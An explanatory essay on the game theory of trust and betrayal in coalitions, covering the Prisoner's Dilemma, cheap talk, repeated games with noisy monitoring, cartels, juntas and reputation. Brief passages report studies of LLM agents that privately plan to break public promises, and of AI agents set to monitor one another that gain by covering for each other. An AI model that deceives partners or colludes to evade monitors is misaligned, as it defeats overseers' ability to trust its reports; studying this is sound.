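# Trust, coalition stability and betrayal when members of a group can hide their intentions from one another

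## What members of a group can hide, and what counts as betrayal

A coalition is a group whose members coordinate their actions for a joint gain and can leave or turn on one another. Business partners, allied states and price-fixing firms form coalitions, and more recently so do AI systems that work on a task together. Members usually have plans and aims that the others can only guess at, and sometimes a member would do better by taking the gain and breaking with the group. Game theorists try to work out when such a group holds together anyway, and experimenters have tested their answers on people and machines.

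Suppose three partners, Ada, Ben and Carla, buy an old building together, restore it and sell it. Until they divide the money from the sale, it sits in a joint account that any of them can draw on. Carla has privately decided to empty the account the day after the sale and go abroad. Until then she turns up for work, pays her share of the bills and talks about the next building. Everything Ada and Ben see her do is what an honest partner would do.

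### Four things a member can hide

Carla's plan is an *intention*, meaning the action, or the rule for choosing actions, that a member has privately settled on. The rule may be conditional. For example, she might run only if the building sells for more than a million. An intention may leave no trace until she acts on it, so Ada could search the accounts thoroughly and still not find it. Carla can also drop it at any moment.

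Carla's *type* consists of her lasting private characteristics, such as what she wants or whether she ever keeps promises. If she would never keep her word with that much money at stake, this was true before she met her partners and will be true in her next venture. Ada can learn something about her type from her record, but the record is a poor guide to what Carla decided this morning.

Carla may also be hiding something she has already done, such as paying a friend's firm twice for the same roof. CORE Econ's *Market successes and failures*, a textbook unit, counts an action as hidden if the other party cannot observe it or if no court can verify it. The second condition can hold without the first. Ada may know about the double payment but be unable to prove it, in which case she can stop trusting Carla but can't get the money back.

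Members can also hide side deals. Carla may have promised Ben a third of the money if he keeps quiet. Both then know the secret, and Ben could betray Carla by telling Ada. This is *selective concealment*, which means revealing some intentions, aims, deeds or deals to some partners while hiding others.

In 1984, two partners at a Massachusetts law firm hid their plan to leave and start a competing firm, according to the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts in *Meehan v. Shaughnessy* (1989). James Meehan and Leo Boyle decided to leave on July 1, then recruited a junior partner and three associates, whom they asked to keep the plan confidential. They took out a loan, arranged a lease and listed the cases they expected to take, with the likely fee for each. Other partners asked Meehan three times whether the rumors of the departure were true, and he denied them each time. The firm's partnership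 agreement required three months' notice, but the group had decided in July to give thirty days, partly because they feared retaliation.

The court held that partners may secretly prepare to compete, and that the lease, the loan and the lists were all permissible. But the two breached their duty in how they went after clients. They had form letters ready to send the moment they gave notice, kept secret which clients they meant to take, and used the old firm's letterhead for a one-sided announcement. Meehan's denials also counted against them, because a partner must give true and full information when another partner demands it. *Leaving Your Law Firm* (2019), advice to departing lawyers from the law firm Sherin and Lodgen, gives the practical rule that a partner need not volunteer plans to leave but must answer honestly if asked.

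That rule protects a hidden plan less than it seems to. When Maurice Shaughnessy, another partner, finally asked Boyle the question, Boyle answered evasively, and Shaughnessy took that as a yes. The notice went out that afternoon. Once partners can ask, silence is evidence, and a member who wants to keep a plan hidden may have to lie.

Hiding things from partners differs from hiding things from outsiders, because only the first bears directly on whether partners can trust one another. Members of a price-fixing cartel may show one another their sales records while they lie to the regulator. Meehan did nearly the opposite when he met an executive of an important client in October to discuss the new firm, weeks before he told his partners.

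### Trust and betrayal

Trust, in the sense that suits a game, is the probability a member assigns to a partner cooperating when betrayal would benefit the partner, together with the member's willingness to act on that estimate. QUT's *Definitions of Trust*, a collection for students, includes Gambetta's similar 1988 definition of trust as the probability that a person we deal with will perform a certain action.

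Many philosophers find this too thin. Critics such as Karen Jones object that it fails to separate trust from mere reliance, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust*. People who rely on an alarm clock are disappointed if it breaks, but only someone they trusted can betray them. The words "when betrayal would pay" capture part of this difference, since nobody needs to trust a partner who has nothing to gain by cheating. Willingness to act captures more of it. Ada may think Carla is 95% likely to be honest and still insist on two signatures for every withdrawal, and to that extent she is relying on the bank rather than trusting Carla.

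Ada's number leaves out Carla's motive. Carla might leave the money alone out of goodwill or because she is afraid of prison, and the number could be the same either way. This omission does no harm as long as the police are watching. If they stop, the motive matters a great deal, and it then counts as part of Carla's type.

Betrayal is breaking an understanding that a partner relied on, in a way that harms that partner. Many things, such as leaving openly, can hurt a partner without being a betrayal. Massachusetts law let a partner in a firm with no fixed term leave at any time, and the agreement at Meehan's firm specified what a departing partner could take. If Meehan and Boyle had given full notice, answered questions truthfully and let both firms make their case to the clients, the remaining partners might still have lost a lot of business, but they would not have been betrayed.

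It is harder to say whether an honest mistake counts as betrayal. Suppose Ben accidentally wires the builders' deposit to the wrong account and his partners lose money. Wikiversity's *Betrayal motivation* (2016) cites a 1998 definition by Elangovan and Shapiro that requires a betrayal to be voluntary and the expectations to be mutually known, so Ben would not have betrayed his partners. The psychologist Emma Barrett, writing for CREST, a British center for research on security threats, allows that people can betray someone without being aware of it, for instance when one side believed in an understanding that the other never knew about. Under the stricter definition, which is more useful for studying incentives, that is a misunderstanding.

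Ada sees only the missing deposit, and error and theft can look the same to her. In *Why don't I trust you now?*, a study of trust in organizations, Elangovan, Auer-Rizzi and Szabo (2007) conclude that managers may get away with a single lapse but cannot repeat it without severe damage. Tolerating one lapse but not a second is reasonable if cheats lapse more often than careless people do.

A member can also change its mind and tell the others before they have made commitments they can't undo. If Carla pulls out the week before they buy the building, Ada and Ben can look for someone else. Moral philosophers disagree about whether a warning is always enough. *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche* (2023), a set of course notes from Pomona College, explains T. M. Scanlon's view that someone who has merely led another person to expect something may be free to give a warning instead, while someone who has promised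 must keep the promise. A game records only the damage, and a warning makes a measurable difference to that.

### One round of the Prisoner's Dilemma

A game is defined by what each player can do and by each player's payoff for every outcome, a number for how much the player values it. In a version without Ben, Ada and Carla each choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate (leave the money for the agreed division) or defect (grab it). In each cell, Ada's payoff comes first.

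| | Carla cooperates | Carla defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Ada defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The exact payoffs don't matter as long as the lone defector gets the most, followed by players who both cooperate, players who both defect, and the lone cooperator. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) write this order as T > R > P > S in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*.

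If Ada cooperates, Carla gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Ada defects, Carla gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Defection is better by 1 in both cases, so it *dominates* cooperation. The same is true for Ada. Both therefore defect and get 0, although they could have had 2 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only *equilibrium*, the only set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing just its own strategy.

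More trust does not give Ada or Carla a reason to cooperate. Let p be the probability that Carla assigns to Ada's cooperating. Cooperating then earns Carla 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, on average, and defecting earns her 3p, which is 1 more whatever the value of p. Trust does matter to a member who would keep her word in any case and could stay out of the venture for a payoff of 0. She does better to join only if 3p − 1 is above zero, which means that p must exceed one third.

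If Carla betrays Ada by defecting while Ada cooperates, Carla gains 1 and Ada loses 3 compared with mutual cooperation, so the pair is worse off by 2. If Carla warns Ada first, Ada can defect too and get 0 instead of −1.

### Why a promise changes nothing here

Suppose now that Ada and Carla talk first, and each promises to cooperate. Their promises are *cheap talk*, messages that bind nobody and don't directly change the sender's payoff. In *Cheap Talk*, the economists Farrell and Rabin (1996) discuss this case, with two people who choose high or low effort in a joint enterprise, and suggest questions a listener should ask.

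One test is whether the speaker would want to be believed only if the statement were true. Farrell and Rabin call a message that passes this test *self-signaling*. Carla's promise fails it. Ada's cooperation raises Carla's payoff from −1 to 2 if Carla means to cooperate, and from 0 to 3 if she means to defect. She gains 3 either way, so she has the same reason to make the promise whether or not she means to keep it.

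The listener should also ask whether the message is *self-committing*, meaning that the speaker would have a reason to follow through if believed. Carla's message also fails this test, because if Ada believes her and cooperates, Carla's best reply is to defect. The test applies only to messages about intentions, since Carla can change her plan in response to what Ada believes but can't change her type. Even if Ada were sure Carla would keep her promise, Ada's own best reply would be to defect. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of promise-breaking by AI systems, measures the temptation to break a promise as the most a player could gain by deviating if everyone else did as announced. If both players promise to cooperate, that gain is 3 − 2 = 1.

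Talk can still be useful. Two friends who want to have dinner together and don't care where can settle it with one sentence, which passes both tests. Other messages pass only one. Suppose two hunters get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits, but if only one hunts stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 8. "I'll hunt stag" is self-committing, because a hunter who expects the other to join in wants to hunt stag. It isn't self-signaling, because a hunter set on rabbits also wants the other to hunt stag, to get 8 instead of 7. Robert Aumann argued that such a message is not credible. Farrell and Rabin acknowledge the force of this argument but suspect that talking would still help the hunters a good deal.

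People do cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma more than the argument predicts. Farrell and Rabin suggest that, for moderate stakes, many people are really playing a different game, because they want to cooperate if the other person does. Suppose guilt about cheating a cooperative partner lowers Carla's payoff for defecting alone from 3 to 1.5, which is less than the 2 she gets when both cooperate. If Ada feels the same way, mutual cooperation becomes a second equilibrium and a promise to cooperate becomes self-committing. The promise still isn't self-signaling, because even if Carla means to defect, she wants Ada to cooperate, which would give her 1.5 instead of 0. Carla and Ada are now in roughly the same position as the hunters, except that Carla's capacity for guilt is part of her type, which Ada can't see.

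She might do better to look at what Carla has done before. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, an experiment with human subjects, compared cheap talk with observing the other player's previous action in several games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. Talk was more effective when the payoffs made messages credible; otherwise, observation was. Observation requires an earlier round, and repeated play also changes the incentives because a betrayed partner can retaliate.

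### Players whose plans can be written down

Some of the newest evidence on hidden intentions comes from games between LLM agents. A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to produce more of it, and an LLM agent is such a model with a goal and a set of actions to choose from. These agents can work out what to do in writing that the experimenter hides from the other players. In every round of the games run by Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), each agent writes a private plan, makes a public announcement and then acts. If an agent breaks its word, the researchers can check whether its plan already said it would. Human subjects can report their plans too, but they may well conceal a plan to betray someone. The paper, *When Agents Lie*, acknowledges that an agent's plan is also generated text and may not reflect the computation behind the action, so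 it uses the term "self-reported premeditation".

### Good for whom?

"Cooperate" in the table means cooperate with the partner, which may not benefit anyone else. Two firms that keep their promise to each other to charge high prices are cooperating, but their customers pay more. Antitrust law discourages competitors from talking about prices even though the talk isn't binding, and Farrell and Rabin think that experiments and common sense generally support this policy. Barrett counts whistleblowing among the betrayals that can benefit society, though she adds that some people may see a whistleblower as a hero and others as a traitor.

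Duclaux and colleagues consider a case of this kind in which some AI safety schemes have AI agents check on one another. If each agent is tempted to report the other, but both prefer mutual silence to mutual reporting, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperating means covering for each other, and defecting means reporting, which is what the people who run the scheme want.

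## When betrayal pays

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Carla gains by betraying Ada whatever Ada does. If they will play again, Ada can respond to a betrayal by refusing to cooperate later, so Carla has to weigh the immediate gain against what she would lose in later rounds. Whether she still gains overall depends on how much she cares about those rounds and how likely Ada is to notice the betrayal.

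### Patience

Suppose Ada and Carla restore one building after another. Each building is one round of the game, with the same payoffs as before. Ada follows a rule called *grim trigger*. She cooperates until Carla defects once, and then Ada defects in every later round.

A payoff one round later is worth only a fraction, δ, of the same payoff today. This discount factor can reflect impatience, or the chance that there won't be another round. If Carla doesn't mind waiting, but the partnership has a one in ten chance of ending for some outside reason after each building, her δ is 0.9.

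If Carla always cooperates, she gets 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + …, which adds up to 2/(1 − δ). If she defects now, she gets 3 and then nothing, since her best reply to a partner who always defects is to defect too. Cooperating is at least as good if

2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, or δ ≥ (3 − 2)/(3 − 0) = 1/3.

The top of the fraction is Carla's gain from betraying Ada, and the bottom is how far her payoff falls once Ada retaliates. A larger gain or milder retaliation raises the threshold.

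If δ is high enough and both partners use grim trigger, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Defecting in every round is also an equilibrium, because nobody gains by cooperating with a partner who always defects. Game theorists have proved more generally, in the *folk theorems*, that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each player more than they could secure alone. So patience makes cooperation possible, but each partner must still expect the other to cooperate.

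In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) removed uncertainty about the other player's strategy by having subjects play against a computer that they knew was using grim trigger. With this experiment's payoffs, the threshold above which cooperation pays was δ = 0.5, where δ is the chance of another round. Among one group of students, first-round cooperation rose from 10% at δ = 0.1 to 76% at δ = 0.7, in the direction the theory predicts. But only 1% to 3% of subjects, depending on the sample, made the payoff-maximizing choice in every round of every game. Around half cooperated at least once after they had triggered the computer's permanent retaliation, when cooperating could only cost them money.

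Many subjects also cooperated for a while and then defected, apparently because they guessed that the current round would be the last. They did this more often as they gained experience. This was a mistake because the chance of another round never changed, so if cooperating was worthwhile at the start, it was worthwhile throughout. People respond to the incentive, but the threshold is not a reliable way to predict what any one person will do.

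### Betrayals that nobody may notice

So far Ada has seen every betrayal. Now Carla can cheat in a way that Ada may miss, such as the double payment for the roof. The detection probability, q, is the chance that Ada notices a betrayal in the round it happens. If she misses it then, she never finds out. This assumes that she cannot infer the betrayal from her own earnings, so the payoffs are averages, and her actual earnings vary enough by luck that one bad result is not proof of cheating.

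Cheating gains Carla 1 today. With probability q it costs her 2 in every later round, and today that stream is worth 2δ/(1 − δ). She has no reason to cheat if

1 ≤ q × 2δ/(1 − δ), or q ≥ (1 − δ)/(2δ).

| δ | What Carla loses if Ada notices | Smallest q that deters her |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 18 | about 0.056 |
| 0.99 | 198 | about 0.005 |

At δ = 0.9, Ada needs to catch only one betrayal in eighteen. At δ = 0.5 she needs to catch half of them, and below δ = 1/3 even catching every betrayal is not enough. Carla can't get around the condition by cheating in every round until Ada catches her, because she faces the same choice each round.

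The calculation assumes that the temptation stays at 1. At δ = 0.9, the future that Carla would lose is worth 18. If emptying the joint account would gain her 20, she will do it even if Ada is certain to notice. Ada can reduce this risk by keeping less money in the account, but not by improving the bookkeeping.

### False alarms

A roof can also cost twice the estimate because the beams were rotten. If Ada treats every overrun as theft, she will eventually punish an honest partner. This will hurt her too, because both get 0 while they are defecting.

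Let f be the chance of an alarm in a round when both partners are honest, and q the chance when one of them betrays the other. With δ = 0.9 and no false alarms, permanent cooperation is worth 20 to each partner. If f is 0.05 and any alarm ends cooperation for good, cooperation is worth 2/(1 − 0.9 × 0.95), or about 13.8, which is almost a third less. False alarms also weaken the deterrent, because Carla has less to lose and might have set off an alarm even if she had been honest. To keep her honest, q now has to be at least 0.13 instead of 0.056.

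The partners could agree to retaliate for only five rounds and then start cooperating again. Cooperation is then worth about 16.9 to each of them, but the milder threat deters Carla only if q is at least 0.21. Shorter retaliation therefore suits partners with good evidence. Partners with poor evidence need the threat of longer retaliation to deter betrayal, even though it hurts them both.

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, proved a limit that holds for every equilibrium of a repeated game with noisy evidence, whether the players all see the same signals or each sees different ones. A player's average one-round gain from deviating can be no larger than

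√[δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × variance of the player's payoff].

Detectability measures how much a deviation changes the distribution of signals. For an alarm that either sounds or doesn't, it is (q − f)²/(f(1 − f)), where q is the chance of an alarm when a partner cheats and f is the chance when the partner is honest. If cheating raises the chance of an alarm by eight percentage points, detectability is about 0.13 when honest partners set off an alarm 5% of the time, but only 0.04 when they set one off 20% of the time. If detectability is very small compared with 1 − δ, where δ is the discount factor, players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma will defect nearly all the time, whatever punishments they use.

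Cartels face this problem when members can't see one another's sales. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that agree to restrict output to keep prices high. Each firm knows its own output and the market price, but not what the others produced. A low price may mean that a member secretly overproduced or that demand was weak. The firms set a trigger price, and whenever the market price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed period and then resume the cartel.

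In equilibrium no firm cheats, because the risk of starting a price war exactly offsets the gain from producing a little more. Falls in demand still set off price wars from time to time, even though the firms can work out that no one cheated. If they let a low price pass for that reason, overproducing would become safe and some firm would start doing it. Fighting is also each firm's best choice while the others are fighting.

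In Green and Porter's model, price wars keep a cartel together. Economists had often read them as a sign that a cartel was falling apart, and some concluded that regulators could leave such industries alone. Green and Porter think their model fits American rail freight in the 1880s well. Porter's estimates for that industry correspond roughly to one price war a year, lasting ten weeks. The estimates are suggestive, but a pattern of prices can't rule out that some railroads really were cheating.

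### When the group knows that someone cheated but not who

Green and Porter's firms sell identical goods at a single price, so they could not punish a suspected member without punishing the others too, and this limitation matters more than the noise.

In *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting*, Radner, Myerson and Maskin (1986) studied two partners who see whether their venture succeeded but not how hard the other one worked. The chance of success is the sum of their efforts, up to a maximum of 1. Success is worth 1 to each partner, and an effort of *a* reduces that partner's payoff by 2.8*a*² (the result holds for a small range of values near 2.8). In a single round, each partner slacks and expects to earn about 0.27, whereas each would expect about 0.36 if both put in the efficient effort. In the repeated game, no equilibrium gives them more than 0.30 each on average,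 however close the discount factor δ is to 1. The loss can disappear only if they don't discount the future at all.

The partners can reach 0.30 if both work harder than is efficient, at an effort of 0.5 each, so that honest partners never fail. Any failure then proves that somebody slacked, and both go back to low effort forever. This removes false alarms, but the extra work cancels most of the gain from cooperating.

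The underlying problem is that the partners can't compensate each other for mistaken punishments. Suppose Ada could judge Ben's work only by its results, while everyone could see hers. Ben would pay her a fine after a bad result, she would pay him a bonus after a good one, and the money would stay in the partnership. If neither can see the other's work, a bad result counts equally against both, so they have to be punished together and nobody receives what they lose.

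A group can deter betrayal if the evidence points to one member more than to another, even if it doesn't prove who is guilty. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, showed that sufficiently patient players can sustain the full range of cooperative outcomes under certain conditions, mainly that one player's deviation never produces the same pattern of public results as another's. Suppose Ben handles the plumbing and Carla the roofing. If the roof goes over budget, Carla pays the others a fine, and if the pipes do, Ben pays. Either may sometimes pay while innocent, but the others receive the money and the partnership survives.

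Radner's partners can't do this because they only ever see success or failure. Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990) argue in *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players* that the cartel's difficulty comes partly from the design of the model. The waste in such models comes from assuming that all the firms behave alike, and it disappears when very patient firms can treat one another differently.

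Identifying the cheat matters more as the group grows. One person's slacking changes the total a lot in a partnership of two but barely changes it in a group of a thousand. In a large group, then, a threat to punish everyone when the total is low gives each member little reason to behave. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, found that if a group relies only on collective punishment, the patience its members need grows almost exponentially with its size.

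Punishing individuals works far better. Suppose a group audits some members at random each round and expels any cheats it finds, with the same gain of 1 and loss of 2 per round as before. At δ = 0.9, a hundred members need six audits a round to raise q, the chance of catching a given cheat, to at least 0.056, and a thousand members need 56. Sugaya and Wolitzky proved a similar result for random monitoring in general, although when monitoring is noisy, the number of audits has to grow slightly faster than the group.

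Sugaya and Wolitzky's example is the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a government-approved cartel with more than 7,000 members that accounts for over 90% of Canadian production. The Federation monitors each member's sales, searches sugar shacks, impounds syrup and can ultimately seize a farm. They know of no evidence that fear of a price war keeps any producer compliant.

### The last round

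The threat of retaliation deters betrayal only if there are later rounds in which to retaliate. Suppose Ada and Carla know from the start that they will restore exactly ten buildings. In the tenth round, neither can be punished later for defecting, so both defect. In the ninth, each knows that the other will defect in the tenth whatever happens now, so neither has a reason to cooperate and both defect. The same reasoning applies to the eighth round, and so on back to the first. This argument, called *backward induction*, rules out cooperation in any game whose length both players know from the start, even one of ten thousand rounds.

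The argument requires the number of rounds to be *common knowledge*, meaning that both partners know when the game ends, each knows that the other knows, and so on without limit. According to *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, a paper from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, a very small departure from common knowledge is enough to make cooperation possible again.

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, kept the assumption that both players know which round is last, but made one player unsure about the other. Ada now assigns a small probability p to Carla being committed to *tit-for-tat*, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying Ada's previous move. Otherwise, Carla is an ordinary player who wants the highest total payoff. Later payoffs are not discounted.

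An ordinary Carla now has a reason to pass as a reciprocator. A reciprocator would never defect against a partner who had just cooperated, so Carla would reveal her type by doing it. Both players would then defect until the end, by backward induction, so the betrayal would earn her at most 3 in total.

Suppose instead that she imitates a reciprocator with n rounds to go. At worst she loses 1 in this round. Ada would earn 2 a round from a real reciprocator, so if enough rounds remain, Ada has a reason to cooperate even if she is probably facing an ordinary player. Kreps and colleagues use this to show that an ordinary Carla can count on at least 2p(n − 2) − 6 from the rounds that follow. Imitating is therefore better than betraying if

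2p(n − 2) − 7 > 3, or n > 5/p + 2.

If p is 0.1, Carla behaves exactly like a reciprocator as long as more than 52 rounds remain. In a game of a thousand rounds, that is the first 948. The length of the dangerous period at the end depends on p, not on the length of the game. Kreps and colleagues point out that their bounds are loose, so betrayal may start much later.

Ada and Carla can cooperate even if Ada has no real doubt about Carla. Suppose Ada knows that Carla is an ordinary player, but Carla isn't sure that Ada knows. Carla will imitate a reciprocator in the hope of fooling Ada, and Ada will act as if she were fooled, because she also gains from the cooperation. Each can be hiding something from the other, and both are better off for it until near the end.

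Not every doubt has this effect. If Ada is unsure whether Carla enjoys mutual cooperation, but Carla has no doubts about Ada, backward induction still applies and both defect in every round. If each is unsure whether the other enjoys it, they may cooperate until the last few rounds, but only if both expect to.

In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the theory directly and found that it predicted behavior fairly well. Some of their subjects knew there was some chance that their opponent was a computer playing tit-for-tat, and Duffy and colleagues report that cooperation rose with that chance.

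In some experiments, betrayal came earlier as people played more of these games, and in others it came later. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalyzed data from five earlier experiments, with 340 subjects, and ran a new one. They think people learn two things. Beginners switch between cooperating and defecting, but with practice they settle on cooperating until a chosen round and defecting from then on, which at first makes early betrayals rarer. Then they gradually start defecting earlier, as backward induction would suggest. This second change can be so slow that much cooperation may remain even after long experience.

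The unraveling of cooperation may also stop. *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games each over twenty weekdays. The first betrayal in a game came earlier and earlier for several days, but its timing stabilized after about a week. Mao and colleagues classify roughly 40% of the players as "resilient cooperators", who didn't join in the unraveling. In such a population, the chance of meeting a committed cooperator is substantial, so players who would rather betray have good reason to wait.

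### Coalitions that hold because nobody dares to start

Some coalitions hold without retaliation because each member can see that it would be the next victim. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) studies groups such as juntas, where no court or constitution can enforce members' promises. Each member has a known amount of power. Any subgroup with more than half of the group's total power can remove the rest for good, and those who remain divide the spoils in proportion to their power. Each member would therefore like to belong to a smaller ruling group, as long as that group doesn't then turn on them.

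Suppose a group has three members, Three, Four and Five, each named for its power. Any two of them can remove the third. If Three and Four removed Five, Four would then remove Three, because Four is stronger. Three can foresee this, so it refuses to join Four. For the same reason, neither Three nor Four will join Five. No pair forms, so all three members survive.

Acemoglu and his colleagues call such a coalition *self-enforcing*, meaning that no subgroup is both strong enough to take over and self-enforcing itself. The definition refers to itself, so one has to work up from the smallest groups. A single member is self-enforcing. A pair with unequal powers isn't, because the stronger member can take over alone. The trio is self-enforcing because none of its pairs is and no single member outweighs the other two combined. If Five's power grew to 8, Five would outweigh the other two combined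 and would remove them both.

Adding Ten, a member with power 10, raises the total to 22, so a subgroup needs more than 11 to take over. Three, Four and Five have 12 between them and already form a self-enforcing trio, so they can remove Ten without fearing one another afterwards. Because of its strength, Ten can't save itself by offering to join some of them against the others. It is stronger than any two of them combined, so it would remove its helpers next.

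These members neither trust one another nor need to, because everyone can see all the powers and incentives. The following variation on the trio, which is not in Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's paper, adds a secret. Four privately proposes to Three that they remove Five together, and promises to leave Three alone afterwards. Three and Four keep the plan secret because Five, if it found out, could warn Three about Four or try to outbid the offer. The shares of the spoils would be as follows.

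| | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trio holds | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Four keeps the pact | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Four breaks the pact | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If something makes the pact credible, such as Three holding documents that would ruin Four, the trio breaks up. Three and Four both gain, and Five has no warning because everything it can observe looks the same as before.

Without a safeguard of this kind, nothing binds Four to its promise, and once Five is gone Four does best by breaking it. If Three recognizes this, it refuses to join and the trio holds. But Three may believe that Four is the kind of member that keeps promises. Let r be the probability that Three assigns to this. Joining is worth 0.43r to Three and refusing is worth 0.25, so Three joins if r is above 7/12, or about 58%. Three's trust then lets Four feign the pact, use Three to remove Five, and remove Three afterwards.

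## How members judge whether a partner can be trusted

Three's decision to join Four depended on how likely it thought Four was to keep a promise. A member can base that estimate on a partner's past behavior or on signs the partner gives off unintentionally. Both can mislead, and past behavior is most likely to mislead when a partner who plans to betray is willing to wait.

### What a good record is worth

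Suppose Ada thinks there is an 80% chance, or odds of 4 to 1, that Carla is loyal and will never cheat. Otherwise Carla is a betrayer, who behaves well in each round with probability m and cheats visibly the rest of the time. Under Bayes' rule, Ada should multiply her odds by the probability of what she saw if Carla is loyal, divided by its probability if Carla is a betrayer. A loyal Carla always behaves well, so each good round multiplies the odds by 1/m, and k good rounds multiply them by (1/m)^k.

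| m | Trust after 10 good rounds | Trust after 50 good rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.999 |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

In this version, a single bad round proves that Carla is a betrayer. Suppose instead that loyal partners also have a bad round 5% of the time, because of rotten beams for example, and that betrayers have a good round 90% of the time (m = 0.9). A good round then multiplies the odds that Carla is loyal by only 0.95/0.9, or about 1.06, while a bad round multiplies them by 0.05/0.1, or 0.5. One bad round lowers Ada's probability that Carla is loyal from 0.8 to 0.67, and a second lowers it to 0.5. Making up for one bad round takes about thirteen good ones, so trust recovers slowly even when nobody holds a grudge.

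However, Carla chooses m. If she is waiting for the money from the sale, she has good reason to behave perfectly until then, and the bottom row of the table applies. It also applies to a member who behaves well only because Ada is watching closely and the partnership has a long future. Ada then learns little from a clean record, because loyal members and patient betrayers act alike. She learns more from rounds in which a betrayer would have cheated. If Carla once returned an overpayment that nobody else had noticed, that is better evidence than years of honest bookkeeping under audit.

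### Starting small

Ada can also create such rounds by controlling how much is at stake. The economist Joel Watson studied this in *Starting Small and Renegotiation* (1999) and *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002), in which two partners are unsure of each other's motives and their venture can grow over time.

Suppose the payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma are multiplied by a stake, which starts at 1 and can rise to 100. Carla is either patient, with a discount factor δ of 0.9, or impatient, with a δ of 0.2. A patient Carla will cooperate as long as Ada does. An impatient Carla's δ is below the threshold of 1/3, so she will betray Ada at some point, and the timing matters.

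If an impatient Carla betrays Ada in the first round, she gets 3. If she waits one round, she gets 2 now and three times the new stake later, which she values today at 0.6 times the new stake. Waiting is better for her only if the new stake is above 1.67. So if Ada raises the stake by half each round, Carla betrays her immediately, when Ada has only 1 to lose. If Ada doubles it each round, Carla waits until it reaches 64 and betrays her then, because the last rise, from 64 to 100, is too small to be worth waiting for.

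At the slower pace, the stake reaches 100 after twelve increases. This delays full cooperation but makes the venture worth trying even for a very suspicious partner. If Ada thinks there is only a 1% chance that Carla is patient, she risks 1 for a 1% chance of a partnership worth about 770 to her today. Watson found that partners can build up to full cooperation however pessimistic they are at first, as long as they start small enough.

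The partners also have to stick to the schedule, so it matters whether they can renegotiate it. Once Carla has cooperated in the first round, Ada knows that Carla is patient, so Ada would like to go straight to 100. But if Carla expects that jump, waiting becomes worthwhile even if she is impatient, and cooperating in the first round no longer shows that she is patient.

Starting with small stakes separates patient partners from impatient ones. It doesn't protect against a disloyal partner who is as patient as a loyal one and plans to wait until there is the most to take.

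### Intentions that leak

So far Carla has been able to hide her plan perfectly. Some philosophers and economists have asked what changes if a person's plans and character show a little, for example in their face or voice.

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier answers the Foole, a character in Hobbes's *Leviathan* who thinks it reasonable to break an agreement whenever he would gain by it. Gauthier compares two dispositions. A *straightforward maximizer*, like the Foole, takes whatever action brings the most personal gain, given what the others do. A *constrained maximizer* keeps agreements with people who seem to be constrained maximizers too, and acts like the Foole toward everyone else. The Foole would do better than a constrained maximizer if nobody could see anyone's disposition, but worse if everyone could, because nobody would make an agreement with him.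 Gauthier was interested in *translucent* people, whose dispositions others can judge better than by guessing but not with certainty.

Esmaeili (2021), in *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained*, sets out the calculation. Scale the payoffs so that a lone defector gets 1 and the victim gets 0. Let u be the payoff when nobody cooperates and v the payoff when both do. The other symbols are

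- r, the share of constrained maximizers in the population;
- g, the chance that two constrained maximizers recognize each other and cooperate;
- e, the chance that a constrained maximizer fails to recognize a straightforward one, who does recognize her and exploits her.

Everyone can count on u as a starting point. A constrained maximizer gains v − u when she meets another and they recognize each other, and loses u when she is exploited. A straightforward maximizer gains 1 − u when he exploits someone. Their expected payoffs are therefore

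constrained: u + rg(v − u) − (1 − r)eu

straightforward: u + re(1 − u)

The constrained maximizer does better if

g/e > (1 − u)/(v − u) + (1 − r)u/[r(v − u)].

The left side measures how much more likely people are to recognize a cooperator than to be fooled by a cheat. The first term on the right compares the gain from exploiting someone with the gain from cooperating. The second term grows as constrained maximizers become rarer, because they then meet more people who might exploit them.

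In Gauthier's example, u is 1/3, v is 2/3 and half the population are constrained maximizers, so g/e must be above 3. If constrained maximizers recognize each other two thirds of the time and are fooled one time in five, g/e is 3.33. Their expected payoff is then 0.411, slightly more than the 0.400 the others expect. With Ada and Carla's payoffs, u is 1/4 and v is 3/4, so g/e must be above 2 if half the population are constrained maximizers and above 6 if only a tenth are.

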